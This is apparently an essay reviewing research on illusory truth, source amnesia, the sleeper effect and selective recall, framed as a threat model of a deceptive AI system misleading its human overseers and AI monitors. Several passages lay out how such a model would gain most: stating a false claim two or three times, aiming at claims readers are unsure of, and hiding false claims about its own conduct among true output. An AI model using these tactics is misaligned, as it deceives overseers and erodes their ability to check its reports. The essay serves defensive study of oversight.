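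Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, tested whether a repeated claim needs the same wording each time to seem more true. They showed 262 people true news headlines three times, either in identical wording or in three versions from different outlets. Participants later rated the truth of headlines on a six-point scale, giving new headlines an average of 3.64, headlines repeated word for word 3.84, and reworded ones 3.81. The effect therefore seems to depend on how easily people grasp the idea rather than how easily they read the sentence. A language model can word one claim in many ways, so anyone counting repetitions in its logs would have to count every version of the claim, not just identical sentences.

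### Knowing better

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a false statement made people rate it as truer even when they knew better. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition sways people only when they have no idea of the answer. The study used statements that contradict common knowledge, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal, and estimated what participants knew using published norms and a quiz after the experiment. Statistical modelling in a second experiment indicated that people sometimes rely on how easy a statement is to process even when they have the right answer in memory, which Fazio and colleagues call knowledge neglect. People who know that the cheetah is the fastest may not think of it when they read about the leopard, because a statement that reads smoothly gives them little reason to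 pause.

Expertise is the usual defence against false claims, so it is discouraging for oversight that repetition can make them seem truer even to people who know better. An engineer who knows that a test suite skips network failures might still find the claim that it "covers everything" more believable by the fifth mention. However, a person can rate a false statement as slightly less absurd the second time and still reject it.

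In 2018 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues extended the research to false headlines that had circulated during the 2016 US presidential election. A single earlier exposure made the headlines seem more accurate, even when a label marked them as disputed or they clashed with the reader's politics. The researchers found no such effect for statements as absurd as "The earth is a perfect square".

Later experiments did find that repetition makes highly implausible statements seem truer, and *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) lists such statements among those that repetition affects. The disagreement may largely be about measurement. Suppose repetition multiplies the odds that someone believes a claim by 1.5. A claim they thought 50% likely rises to 60%, but one they thought 2% likely rises only to 3%, a change that would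 hardly show on a six-point scale. A deceptive model would therefore gain most from repeating claims that its readers are unsure about, which are also the ones they are least equipped to recognize as false.

### The first few repetitions do most of the work

Hassan and Barber measured how belief grows with the number of repetitions. They showed people trivia statements for four seconds at a time, up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 in another, and asked them only how interesting each one was. A week later, 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second rated the truth of old and new statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

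| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, up to 9 exposures | Average truth rating, up to 27 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

A single exposure produced about half of the total gain in each experiment. In the longer experiment, the next eight exposures together added 0.52 points, less than the first one alone, and the last 18 added 0.09, too little to distinguish from chance. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic, which fits the ratings better than a straight line, but the ratings level off even sooner than a logarithmic curve would. On their logarithmic scale, the second through ninth exposures should have added well over twice as much as the first.

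The experiments were small, and their effects were larger than the average in the meta-analyses. Participants also went through hundreds of statements in about an hour, and Hassan and Barber suspect that boredom strengthened the effect. Repetition at work is usually more spread out, and *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites research in which spaced repetitions had stronger effects. Each repetition of a claim in a daily status report could therefore make it more believable than a repetition within a single hour would.

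Heavy repetition can also arouse suspicion. In a study by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback, people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition had opposing effects on belief in the claim. It made the claim seem more believable, but it also made readers feel more strongly that the founder was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the founder and their belief in the claim. Yet *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) finds that repetition can raise trust in the source. The founder's obvious interest in the claim may explain the difference.

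A deceptive model would get most of the benefit of repetition, and arouse little suspicion, by stating a claim two or three times. This repetition would be hard to spot because honest reports also mention important claims two or three times. But the threat is limited, since a model that can repeat a claim a hundred times gains little more than one that can repeat it ten times.

### How long the effect lasts

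The explanations predict different effects of delay. If repeated claims seem true because they are easier to process, the effect should shrink as time passes after the first reading. Another account holds that people forget where they first met a claim, credit it to a separate source and so treat the second encounter as confirmation. A delay might then strengthen the effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had 567 people read statements, then rate the truth of those and new ones immediately, a day, a week or a month later. Repeated statements got higher ratings at every interval, averaging 4.52 against 4.14 for new ones, but the advantage shrank as the delay grew, which favours ease of processing as the main cause.

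Ye and colleagues found a less regular pattern across studies. The average effect was 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. Studies with different delays also differ in other ways, so the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, which varied only the delay, is better evidence that the effect fades. The effect is still present after a month, and a system in daily use would repeat the claim long before then.

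### Asking about truth at the start

How much repetition makes a claim seem true depends heavily on what people do when they first see it. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect of repetition was 0.47 when people simply read the statements and 0.42 when they did something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting the statements were. It fell to 0.10, which is not reliably above zero, when people judged whether each statement was true. Griffin and colleagues also found that repetition did not increase human participants' truth ratings when they had rated truth the first time. Judging truth probably leads people to search their memory for what they already know, so they rely less on how easy the statement is to read.

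This protection seems to be short-lived. In research cited by Ye and colleagues, it disappeared after about two days. That would explain why Hasher and colleagues still found the effect even though their students judged truth in every session, because the sessions were two weeks apart. An overseer who checks a claim on Monday may be relying on its familiarity again by Thursday.

Milder prompts help less. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, had people read claims as questions, which reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In the meta-analysis, general warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether people saw them before the first reading or before the test. Specific information worked much better. When people learned that a particular statement was false, they later rated it as less true than new statements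 on average, with an effect of −0.18. This worked best when people learned which statements were false after reading all of them, though only seven results support that finding. Short "false" or "disputed" labels did little, but that finding rests on even fewer results.

Correcting specific claims is therefore more promising than telling readers to be careful, but someone has to know which claims are false. This is hardest to find out when the overseer's only source is the model itself.

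### When repetition deserves trust

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, show with a formal model that believing repeated claims improves accuracy when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes errs. The idea is simple to work through. Suppose a source is α times as likely to report any given true statement as any given false one, and chooses afresh each time it speaks. Each hearing then multiplies the odds that the statement is true by α, so that after *n* hearings

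odds of truth = initial odds × α*ⁿ*.

If a source is three times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false (α = 3), a listener who starts at even odds should put the probability that the claim is true at 75% after one hearing, 90% after two and 96% after three. If the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false, α is below 1 and each repetition should lower belief.

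The calculation assumes that each report is made independently. If the source only repeats what it said before, hearing it again adds no evidence, and belief should stay at 75%. The same is true of several sources that copy one another. A manager might read a claim in a chatbot's answer, an automatic meeting summary and a colleague's memo. If three people had checked the claim separately, 96% confidence would be justified. But if one model wrote all three texts, the same error could appear in each, and the manager should be no more confident than after reading the first. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes even without coordinating, because they share the same training.

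People are poor at noticing whether a repeated claim comes from one person or several. In their second experiment, Pillai and Fazio showed 229 people headlines three times, beside a photograph of either the same person or a different person each time. Participants knew they would be asked about the sharers. Their average belief rating was 3.81 for headlines from one person and 3.79 for those from three, compared with 3.66 for new headlines. When they were asked how many people had shared each headline, they guessed 1.92 on average when the answer was one and 2.11 when it was three. Pillai and Fazio again found no difference in belief in a third experiment, in which the three people also used different wording.

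People gave a claim as much credit when one person repeated it as when a group made it, and they remembered nearly two people making it when there had been only one. People do respond to agreement when they can see it all at once, as in a thread of comments or a statement that 97% of scientists agree. They have trouble when the repetitions are scattered among other material and they have to keep count in memory, which is how most of them would encounter a model's claims at work.

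People do adjust somewhat to the quality of what they read. Orchinik and colleagues showed nearly 5,000 people a set of headlines, half true and half false, that repeated over three rounds. For some people the other headlines were mostly true, and for others they were mostly false. Repetition raised belief by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and this effect differed by 1.5 points between the two groups. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that most people in the mostly false group showed no effect, and that some came to believe the repeated headlines less.

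This is reassuring about sources that lie constantly, but less so about a capable AI system. Repetition has its full effect when most of what people read from a source is true, so if a model is right about nearly everything, repeating a few false claims about its own conduct would make them seem truer. Warning people about the source may not help much, since Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which the effect persisted when people knew that the source was unreliable. The source's apparent motive may matter more. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were more likely to believe false information from a speaker who was indifferent to the truth than from a liar, and in which repetition made the indifferent speaker's statements seem much truer.

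### When an AI system does the repeating

Few experiments have tested how repetition by an AI system affects people's beliefs, and those that exist are short. In the most direct one, *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a version of ChatGPT reword false posts about the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic. They showed 1,200 Americans sets of ten posts, seven of which carried the false message, either in identical wording or reworded by the AI. A control group saw other posts.

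Repetition did not significantly raise belief in the false claims, whether the posts were identical or reworded. People who saw the reworded posts gave higher estimates than the control group of how much of the public agreed with the campaign's broad message, but even these estimates did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the identical posts. These results don't show that AI paraphrasing works better than copying and pasting.

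The null result doesn't rule out an effect on belief. Participants started out sceptical, rating the exact claims at about 2.5 on a six-point scale, which left little room for the effect to show. Republicans in the control group found the claims more plausible, rating them at 3.9, and in an exploratory analysis the AI-reworded posts raised belief more among Republicans than among Democrats. Dash and colleagues also note that participants didn't judge repeated claims alongside new ones, as participants in most studies of the effect do. Without that contrast, people may not notice that one claim is easier to take in than another.

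Repetition may also make AI-generated images more believable. According to Earth.com's *Repeated fake images trick your brain into thinking they're real*, Guy Grinfeld and colleagues at Tel Aviv University found that people judged such images more credible after seeing them repeatedly. Grinfeld calls this mere exposure, but it belongs with the illusory truth effect because the study concerned credibility rather than liking. AI generated the images, but the researchers controlled the repetition. To test the threat more directly, researchers could have an assistant occasionally mention a false claim during weeks of real work, then test its users after a delay.

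### Language models as readers

Language models may also become more likely to treat a claim as true after repeated exposure to it. Developers could use models to monitor other models, and a monitor with this tendency would share its human overseer's weakness. The tendency in models is not direct evidence about people.

Griffin and colleagues also used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to simulate 1,000 participants in addition to the people they tested. The simulated participants showed the same pattern as the people. Earlier exposure to a claim raised their ratings of its truth but not of its interest, importance or cheerfulness. It had no effect when the first task was also to rate truth.

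Later models differ in their behavior. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models play a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale, either for truth or for one of the three other qualities that Griffin and colleagues had used. Repeating this with 100 statements and many variations produced 336,000 ratings.

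| Model tested by Bouleimen and colleagues | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | Raised truth ratings in particular, as in people |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Raised ratings in general, as mere exposure would |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Raised truth ratings slightly and lowered others |
| GPT-5-nano | Left truth ratings unchanged, with mild scepticism toward repeated content |

The results also depended heavily on the particular statement and the posts around it. All four models are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and they were playing a social media user, so their ratings may partly be predictions of how such a person would react. The study therefore can't show how a current model would behave as a monitor, but it gives developers reason to test each candidate separately instead of assuming that models either share the human error or are free of it.

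The way a monitor receives logs could matter as much as which model it is. In this experiment, the repetitions and the ratings shared one context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Griffin and colleagues point out that a model tested in a separate prompt would retain nothing from the earlier exposure. So a monitor that starts afresh with each log should not rate a claim as truer because earlier logs repeated it, while one that reads a month of logs together might. However, a monitor that reads one log at a time can't tell that a claim keeps coming back.

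## Forgetting where a claim came from

Someone who has read the same claim five times can still discount it if they remember that every mention came from the AI system they are checking. But people often remember a claim and forget where it came from. The few experiments on AI-written text suggest that readers remember very little about whether an AI wrote it.

### How people work out a source

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) introduced the framework that guides most of this research, in which people infer a memory's source instead of retrieving a stored label. The clues they use include where and when something seems to have happened, how it looked or sounded, and what they were thinking at the time. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of outside events usually contain more sensory detail, while memories of a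 person's own plans and imaginings contain more traces of thinking.

When a memory has few such clues, people judge its source by what seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits that newspaper's politics. This usually works, but it fails when a statement appears somewhere unexpected. A claim about last night's server errors sounds like something from the server log, so a person who read it only in a model's summary may later think it came from the log.

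Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, explain that a rough memory can be enough to recognise something, whereas identifying its source requires a more complete one. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, poor attention harms memory for sources more than it harms recognition, and people confuse similar sources more often. Both problems probably affect AI-written text, because people ask for summaries so that they can read quickly, and answers in a chat window look much alike.

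*Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) reports that people made more errors about where material came from when they repeatedly recalled it without considering its source. A team that opens each weekly meeting by reviewing what it knows about an AI system, but never how it learned it, could gradually forget which claims came from the system itself.

### Forgetting, confusing and borrowing

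Source amnesia takes several forms, which differ in what the person is likely to do next. Suppose an AI system tells an engineer that a software library is safe to upgrade. A month later, the engineer may remember the claim but not where it came from. This feels normal, because people can know something without remembering the event where they learned it, as *Who Said What?* points out. The engineer may instead wrongly remember reading the claim in the library's official release notes, which is source confusion. Or they may believe they worked it out themselves, which psychologists call cryptomnesia, or unconscious borrowing.

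An engineer who can't name a claim's source has a reason to look for it, but source confusion removes that reason because the claim already seems to have a respectable origin. Unconscious borrowing may be the hardest error to correct, since people rarely ask for evidence of a conclusion they remember reaching. The consequences depend on the claim as much as on the kind of error. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* mentions people who tell a joke to the person they heard it from, and people who mistake a dream of sexual abuse for a real childhood event.

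### How a distrusted message can gain influence

Forgetting a source matters most when the source was the reason to doubt the claim. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces this idea to research on American soldiers during the Second World War. Carl Hovland and two colleagues measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. One explanation was that viewers had at first dismissed the film as propaganda, then later remembered its content without thinking of who made it. This growth in the influence of a distrusted message became known as the sleeper effect.

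The army study used a single film, so it could not show that distrust of the source was responsible. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, therefore gave Yale history students identical articles with different names at the end. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (considered trustworthy by 94% of students) or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* (1%). Each student read four articles, two from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones, and answered questions about their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

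Students learned as many facts from the distrusted sources as from the trusted ones, and forgot them at a similar rate. But immediately after reading, the net share of cases in which students' opinions had moved toward the article's position was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the shares were 12.3% and 14.0%. *Pravda* had no net effect on its 36 readers at first, but after four weeks a net five of them had moved toward the article's position.

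Most students still remembered who wrote the articles. After four weeks, 55% of those who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source, or had no opinion, could still name it, as could 77% of those who had agreed with it. Hovland and Weiss concluded that a source's effect can wear off without people forgetting the source, if it stops coming to mind when they think about the subject. An overseer might therefore correctly name who made a claim when asked, yet not think of the source when deciding whether to act on the claim. A test of source memory therefore can't fully show whether the overseer will take the source into account.

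The experiment is weaker evidence for a rise in influence than those percentages suggest. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and there was no comparison group that didn't read the articles, so some of the change may have had other causes. Kumkale and Albarracín distinguish between absolute and relative sleeper effects. In an absolute effect, a distrusted message gains influence over time compared with a group that never received it. In a relative effect, the message only loses less influence than the same message from a trusted source. They also exclude cases in which a message first pushes people away from its position and they later drift back, because those people have only returned to their original view.

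Later researchers often failed to find the absolute effect, and a 1973 review recommended giving up on it. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) then reported 16 experiments on when it occurs. The effect appeared mostly when people learned of the reason for doubt after reading the message. The researchers proposed that the message and the reason for doubt act like two opposing messages whose effects fade at different rates, and that the effect of whichever comes first lasts longer.

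Suppose, for illustration, that an article raises a reader's agreement by 4 points and a warning after it lowers agreement by 4, so the reader's opinion doesn't change. A month later, the article keeps half its effect and the warning keeps a quarter, so agreement is 2 − 1 = 1 point higher than before the reader saw either. If the warning had lowered agreement by only 1 point, agreement would have fallen over the month from 3 points above its original level to 1.75. There would be no sleeper effect, because the warning had little effect to lose.

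The meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín supports these conditions. Distrusted messages gained more influence when both the arguments and the warning had a strong initial effect, when the warning came last, and when readers were able and motivated to think about the message. The textbook page *persuasion and attitude change* adds that, in experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, people had to rate the communicator's trustworthiness straight after the warning for the effect to occur. It concludes that the effect is a by-product of special circumstances.

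Overseers meet some of these conditions, since they are paid to think carefully about what they read. But they usually know from the start that a model wrote the report, which makes a sleeper effect less likely. The risk would be greater if they accepted a report's arguments and only then learned that the model that wrote it had failed an honesty test. They might discount the report at first but rely on it again a month later.

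### Remembering that an AI wrote it

People can discount a claim for coming from an AI system only if they took in its source. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people take in this information without prompting. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz by looking things up online. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, such as chatbots, and three with human-written content, such as encyclopedias. The researchers didn't point out this division. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, half of them on AI sites, each in a simplified screenshot of the site.

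After an unrelated task, participants took a memory test they hadn't been told about. They saw the 84 statements again, mixed with 42 new ones, and had to say whether each was new or which of the six sites it had appeared on. Someone who saw a statement on ChatGPT but credited it to Gemini may have forgotten the site but remembered that it was an AI. However, they could also have picked Gemini by chance, so counting such answers would exaggerate what people remember.

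To separate memory from guessing, Metzger and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree model. The model represents each answer as the end of a path through a series of mental steps, and gives each step a probability. For an old statement from an AI site, the steps are:

1. The person recognises the statement with probability *D*.
2. If they recognise it, they remember the exact site with probability *c*.
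3. If they don't remember the site, they remember that it was an AI site with probability *d*, and pick one of the three at random.
4. If they don't remember that either, they guess that it was an AI site with probability *a*, and again pick one of the three.
5. If they didn't recognise the statement in the first place, they guess that it is old with probability *b*, and then guess a site as in step 4.

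The researchers then found the probabilities that best fit everyone's answers.

| Step in the model used by Metzger and colleagues | AI sites | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a statement (*D*) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Remembering the exact site (*c*) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Remembering the kind of site (*d*) | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Guessing that an unrecognised statement is old (*b*) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Guessing this kind of site (*a* for AI, 1 − *a* for human) | 0.51 | 0.49 |

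Participants remembered the statements well and almost nothing about where those from AI sites had come from. With these values, the share of AI statements that people call old is

*D* + (1 − *D*)*b* = 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.45 ≈ 0.88.

Because *d* is zero, the only ways to reach the right site are to remember it or to guess it. A guess succeeds with probability *a*/3 = 0.17, so the share of AI statements that people trace to the right site is

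*D*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*/3] + (1 − *D*)*b* × *a*/3 = 0.79 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.17) + 0.21 × 0.45 × 0.17 ≈ 0.16.

Someone who called the same 88% of statements old and chose among the six sites by rolling a die would be right for just under 15% of all the statements. By the same calculation, people would credit about 51% of the AI statements they called old to an AI site, about the same as a coin toss. They would credit about 56% of the human statements they called old to a human site.

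The estimates are too imprecise to show that people remember human authorship better than AI authorship. The standard error of *d* is 0.06 for AI sites and 0.05 for human sites, so the true values could be the same, and people may remember AI authorship perhaps one time in ten.

Metzger and colleagues raise a more serious caution, that participants may have ignored the difference between AI and human authors because they ignored the websites altogether. Participants were also very bad at remembering individual sites, which suggests that they barely took in any source. They were tested in the same session, so they had little time to forget what they had noticed. The cover story also gave them no reason to notice sources, since a quiz team gets its point wherever the answer came from. The result probably applies more to someone skimming search results than to an overseer whose job is to check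 one particular model. The researchers plan a follow-up that makes the sources more prominent.

### Mistaking an AI's idea for one's own

People who write with an AI system have more reason to notice its contribution, because they have to ask for its help. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people each came up with 40 ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, copying its text into the form. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work.

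| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When the chatbot supplied an idea and the person wrote it up, people were much worse than chance at identifying its source, mostly mistaking the idea for their own. They were nearly as confident as they were about ideas that really were theirs. With these chatbot-supplied ideas, they were if anything slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so asking how sure they were would not have exposed the error.

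Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a processing tree model to their data and estimated that the probability of remembering the source of a recognised item was 0.39 for ideas and 0.62 for sentences. When people had forgotten the source, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the chatbot. These results fit the source monitoring framework. An idea has no typeface or wording to recall, and writing about it adds traces of the person's own thinking, whereas a polished sentence looks like something a chatbot would write.

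The researchers conclude that people remember sources better when they use AI throughout or not at all, but the study's design allows a less flattering explanation. The second session showed the sentences but not the original ideas, so people may have judged who wrote each sentence and assumed that the idea had the same source. That shortcut gives the right answer only when the idea and sentence share a source. People who used it would seem to have a good memory for work done entirely with AI, even if they remembered little about it.

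People also claimed work they had never done. They said they remembered about 39% of the unseen solutions to problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had made each of these solutions distinctive by including an invented product or other proper name. Someone who has approved dozens of similar AI-drafted changes may likewise misremember whether they reviewed a particular one.

People can also confuse the source of false information that bears on a decision, which can do more harm than borrowing an idea about ocean plastic. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two studies, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people chose a medication after reading standardised information and an AI system's reply. The replies contained hallucinations (false content) of varying severity. In the first study, stronger hallucinations changed how participants understood a risk and how they weighed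 a drug's speed against how long it lasts. They also made participants more likely to confuse the reply with the standardised information, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism.

In the second study, participants talked through their decisions aloud. Those who were given stronger hallucinations used more of the false content in their reasoning, relied less on the original evidence and were less critical of what they had read. When they later recalled the interaction, they reasoned less about where the information had come from. Effects on what participants passed on to others and on their later reflections were more limited.

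People may easily misattribute an invented mechanism because they can use it to explain a choice. Their memory of the mechanism then includes traces of their own reasoning, which, according to the framework, people take as a sign that a thought is their own. If so, asking overseers to explain a decision could strengthen a false belief as easily as expose it, unless they must also point to the record for each claim they use.

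### What AI labels can do

Labels on AI-written text are meant to help readers decide how much to trust it. For a label to keep working over time, readers must notice it, trust the text less because of it, and remember it when they use the information. There is evidence that readers fail at each step.

Metzger and colleagues found that people may not notice the source at all, though their screenshots did not carry an explicit label. Readers who do notice the source don't always respond to it. Sim and colleagues found that an AI label had no effect on memory errors. Other experiments have found that labels affect belief. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, whether the headlines were true or false.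 Such labels make readers more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

Even a label that lowers trust can lose its effect later. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on fake news helped only briefly and that readers' political bias returned with time. It explains that a sleeper effect is likely because readers who see the story again without the label, perhaps when a friend sends it, may no longer connect it with the reason to disbelieve it. This might happen quickly. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a 45-minute pause before the test, chosen because the immediate effects of source credibility were expected to have disappeared by then.

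No published experiment has tracked an AI label from a clear effect at the time of reading to the loss of that effect weeks later, so the claim that labels fail in this way is inferred from older research on other sources. That research also suggests that a label at the top of a text would keep its effect longer than one at the bottom, since warnings that came first seldom produced a sleeper effect. Repeating the label when people make their decision should help more, because they would not have to remember it. Hovland and Weiss expected that attaching the source's name to the opinion question would bring back people's original reaction to the source.

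The label would have to stay attached to the claim whenever someone copies it. If someone copies a sentence from an AI-written summary into a slide, and a colleague copies the slide into a proposal, the proposal's reader won't see a notice on the original summary. Zindulka and colleagues argue that rules on disclosing AI use can't depend on people's memory, and that software should log which ideas and passages came from AI. Such a log would also protect people who wrongly remember their own work as the AI's.

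### Discrediting the source or correcting the claim

If readers don't discount AI-written text on their own initiative, someone could explain why AI systems are unreliable or say what is wrong with the particular text. Spearing and colleagues compared these approaches in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written the article, but the byline named either ChatGPT or a fictional human author, and the instructions repeated that name twice in bold. A control group read an article with no misleading content. Everyone then did a word puzzle for a minute and rated their agreement with seven statements about the policy.

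The article influenced people to a similar extent whether they thought an AI or a person had written it. In the first experiment, some participants first read a passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and make things up. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but didn't reduce the article's influence on them. ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect on either measure, and neither did a passage praising AI.

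The second experiment used a new article with invented experts and statistics. This time, some participants read a correction afterwards. The 77-word correction summarised the main criticisms of the policy and said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. It reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A longer version of the passage about AI's unreliability reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The two reductions did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't establish that correcting the content works better than discrediting the source. Participants who read both did not differ measurably from the control group.

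The most likely reason general distrust achieved so little is that readers could not use it. Someone who has just learned that AI systems invent statistics still can't tell which of the statistics in front of them are invented. The correction gave readers criticisms they could weigh against the article. The experiment also mostly measured persuasion by argument, since people rated their agreement with a policy minutes after reading a case for it. It provides little evidence about claims whose source people have had weeks to forget.

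People who read only the correction still agreed with the article's position more than the control group did. This is an example of the continued influence effect. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) describe two memory-based explanations in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*. One is that people never fully work the correction into their understanding of what happened. In the standard experiment about a warehouse fire, retracting the claim about flammable liquids leaves the fire without a cause, so people keep the liquids in the story. The other is that people store both the claim and its correction but recall only the claim when they reason about the event. This second explanation resembles the sleeper effect, except that people fail to recall a correction rather than a distrusted source.

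People may also keep believing a corrected claim without any memory failure. They have some reason to if they consider the original source more reliable than whoever corrected it. In that case, discrediting the source should weaken their belief. Ecker and colleagues tested this by having 292 people read invented news reports and then answer questions that measured, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they relied on a false claim.

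| What followed the false claim in the experiment by Ecker and colleagues | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.87 |
| The source had a conflict of interest | 5.17 |
| The claim was wrong | 4.62 |
| Both | 4.17 |
| (No false claim in the report) | 4.11 |

Discrediting the source removed about 62% of the claim's effect, correcting the claim removed 82%, and doing both removed nearly all of it, compared with reports that contained no false claim. Discrediting worked much better here than Spearing and colleagues found. The discrediting concerned a particular person with a motive to mislead on that subject, and it came straight after the claim. It also included a statement that readers should disregard the claim, which is close to a correction, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of discrediting a source alone.

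A second experiment, with 564 people, is more relevant to AI systems. Telling people that a source had made false claims before reduced their reliance on its claim from 6.63 to 4.71 when the source was an individual, but only from 6.71 to 5.30 when it was a media outlet. Ecker and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that people may hold outlets to a lower standard because they publish so much that some of it is inevitably wrong. Users may well excuse a chatbot for the same reason. An overseer who hears that a model has made false statements before might think the same is true of every model, and still believe its current statement.

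Both papers measured reliance within minutes, when readers could easily remember what they had just learned about the source. Research on the sleeper effect suggests that over several weeks, people will stop connecting a claim with the fact that its source was discredited. People can forget a correction too, but one that supplies the true account gives them something to recall in place of the false one, even if they have forgotten who made either claim.

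## Steering recall without saying anything false

An overseer who has worked with an AI system for a year has many memories of it, good and bad, but only a few come to mind when someone asks whether it is reliable. A report containing only true sentences could change the overseer's answer by bringing back mostly good memories, and a fact-checker would find no error in it.

### What comes to mind, and how easily

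People remember more of an event when something reminds them of it, which psychologists call cued recall. The cue might be a photograph, a place name or a line in a report, and it works best if it is specific and was present during the event. Whoever chooses the cues therefore has some control over what people remember.

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people heard the names of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and afterwards said the list had more men. But they also recalled about 50% more of the famous names, so they may have relied on which names they remembered rather than on how easily those names came to mind.

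Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated these explanations. They asked 40 students to describe six or twelve examples of their own behaviour, either all assertive or all unassertive. Most people can easily think of six but struggle to think of twelve. Students who described twelve assertive acts had twice as much evidence of being assertive as those who described six, yet they rated themselves less assertive, at 5.2 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.3. Students who described unassertive acts rated themselves more assertive after twelve examples (6.2) than after six (5.2). The statistical support was marginal, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern. The students seem to have concluded that behaviour so hard to remember could not be typical of them.

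Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a further experiment in which participants blamed distracting music for their difficulty in recalling examples of their own assertiveness. Because they had this explanation, they did not take the difficulty as a sign that they were unassertive. They judged by the number of examples instead, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve than after recalling six.

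Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) notes that people sometimes base their judgments on the number of examples even though the experimenter chose that number. According to Leung, a meta-analysis of 263 studies by Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) found that the ease-of-retrieval effect reverses among experts and people with firm attitudes. A review form that asks for a dozen past failures might therefore reassure a new overseer who struggles to think of them and worry an experienced one who recalls them easily.

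### Remembering some things at the expense of others

Recalling some memories can make related ones harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork demonstrated it in 1994 with pairs of words such as "fruit" and "orange". People practised recalling half the words from some categories and none from others. Twenty minutes later, they were worse at recalling the other words from the practised categories than words from the unpractised categories.

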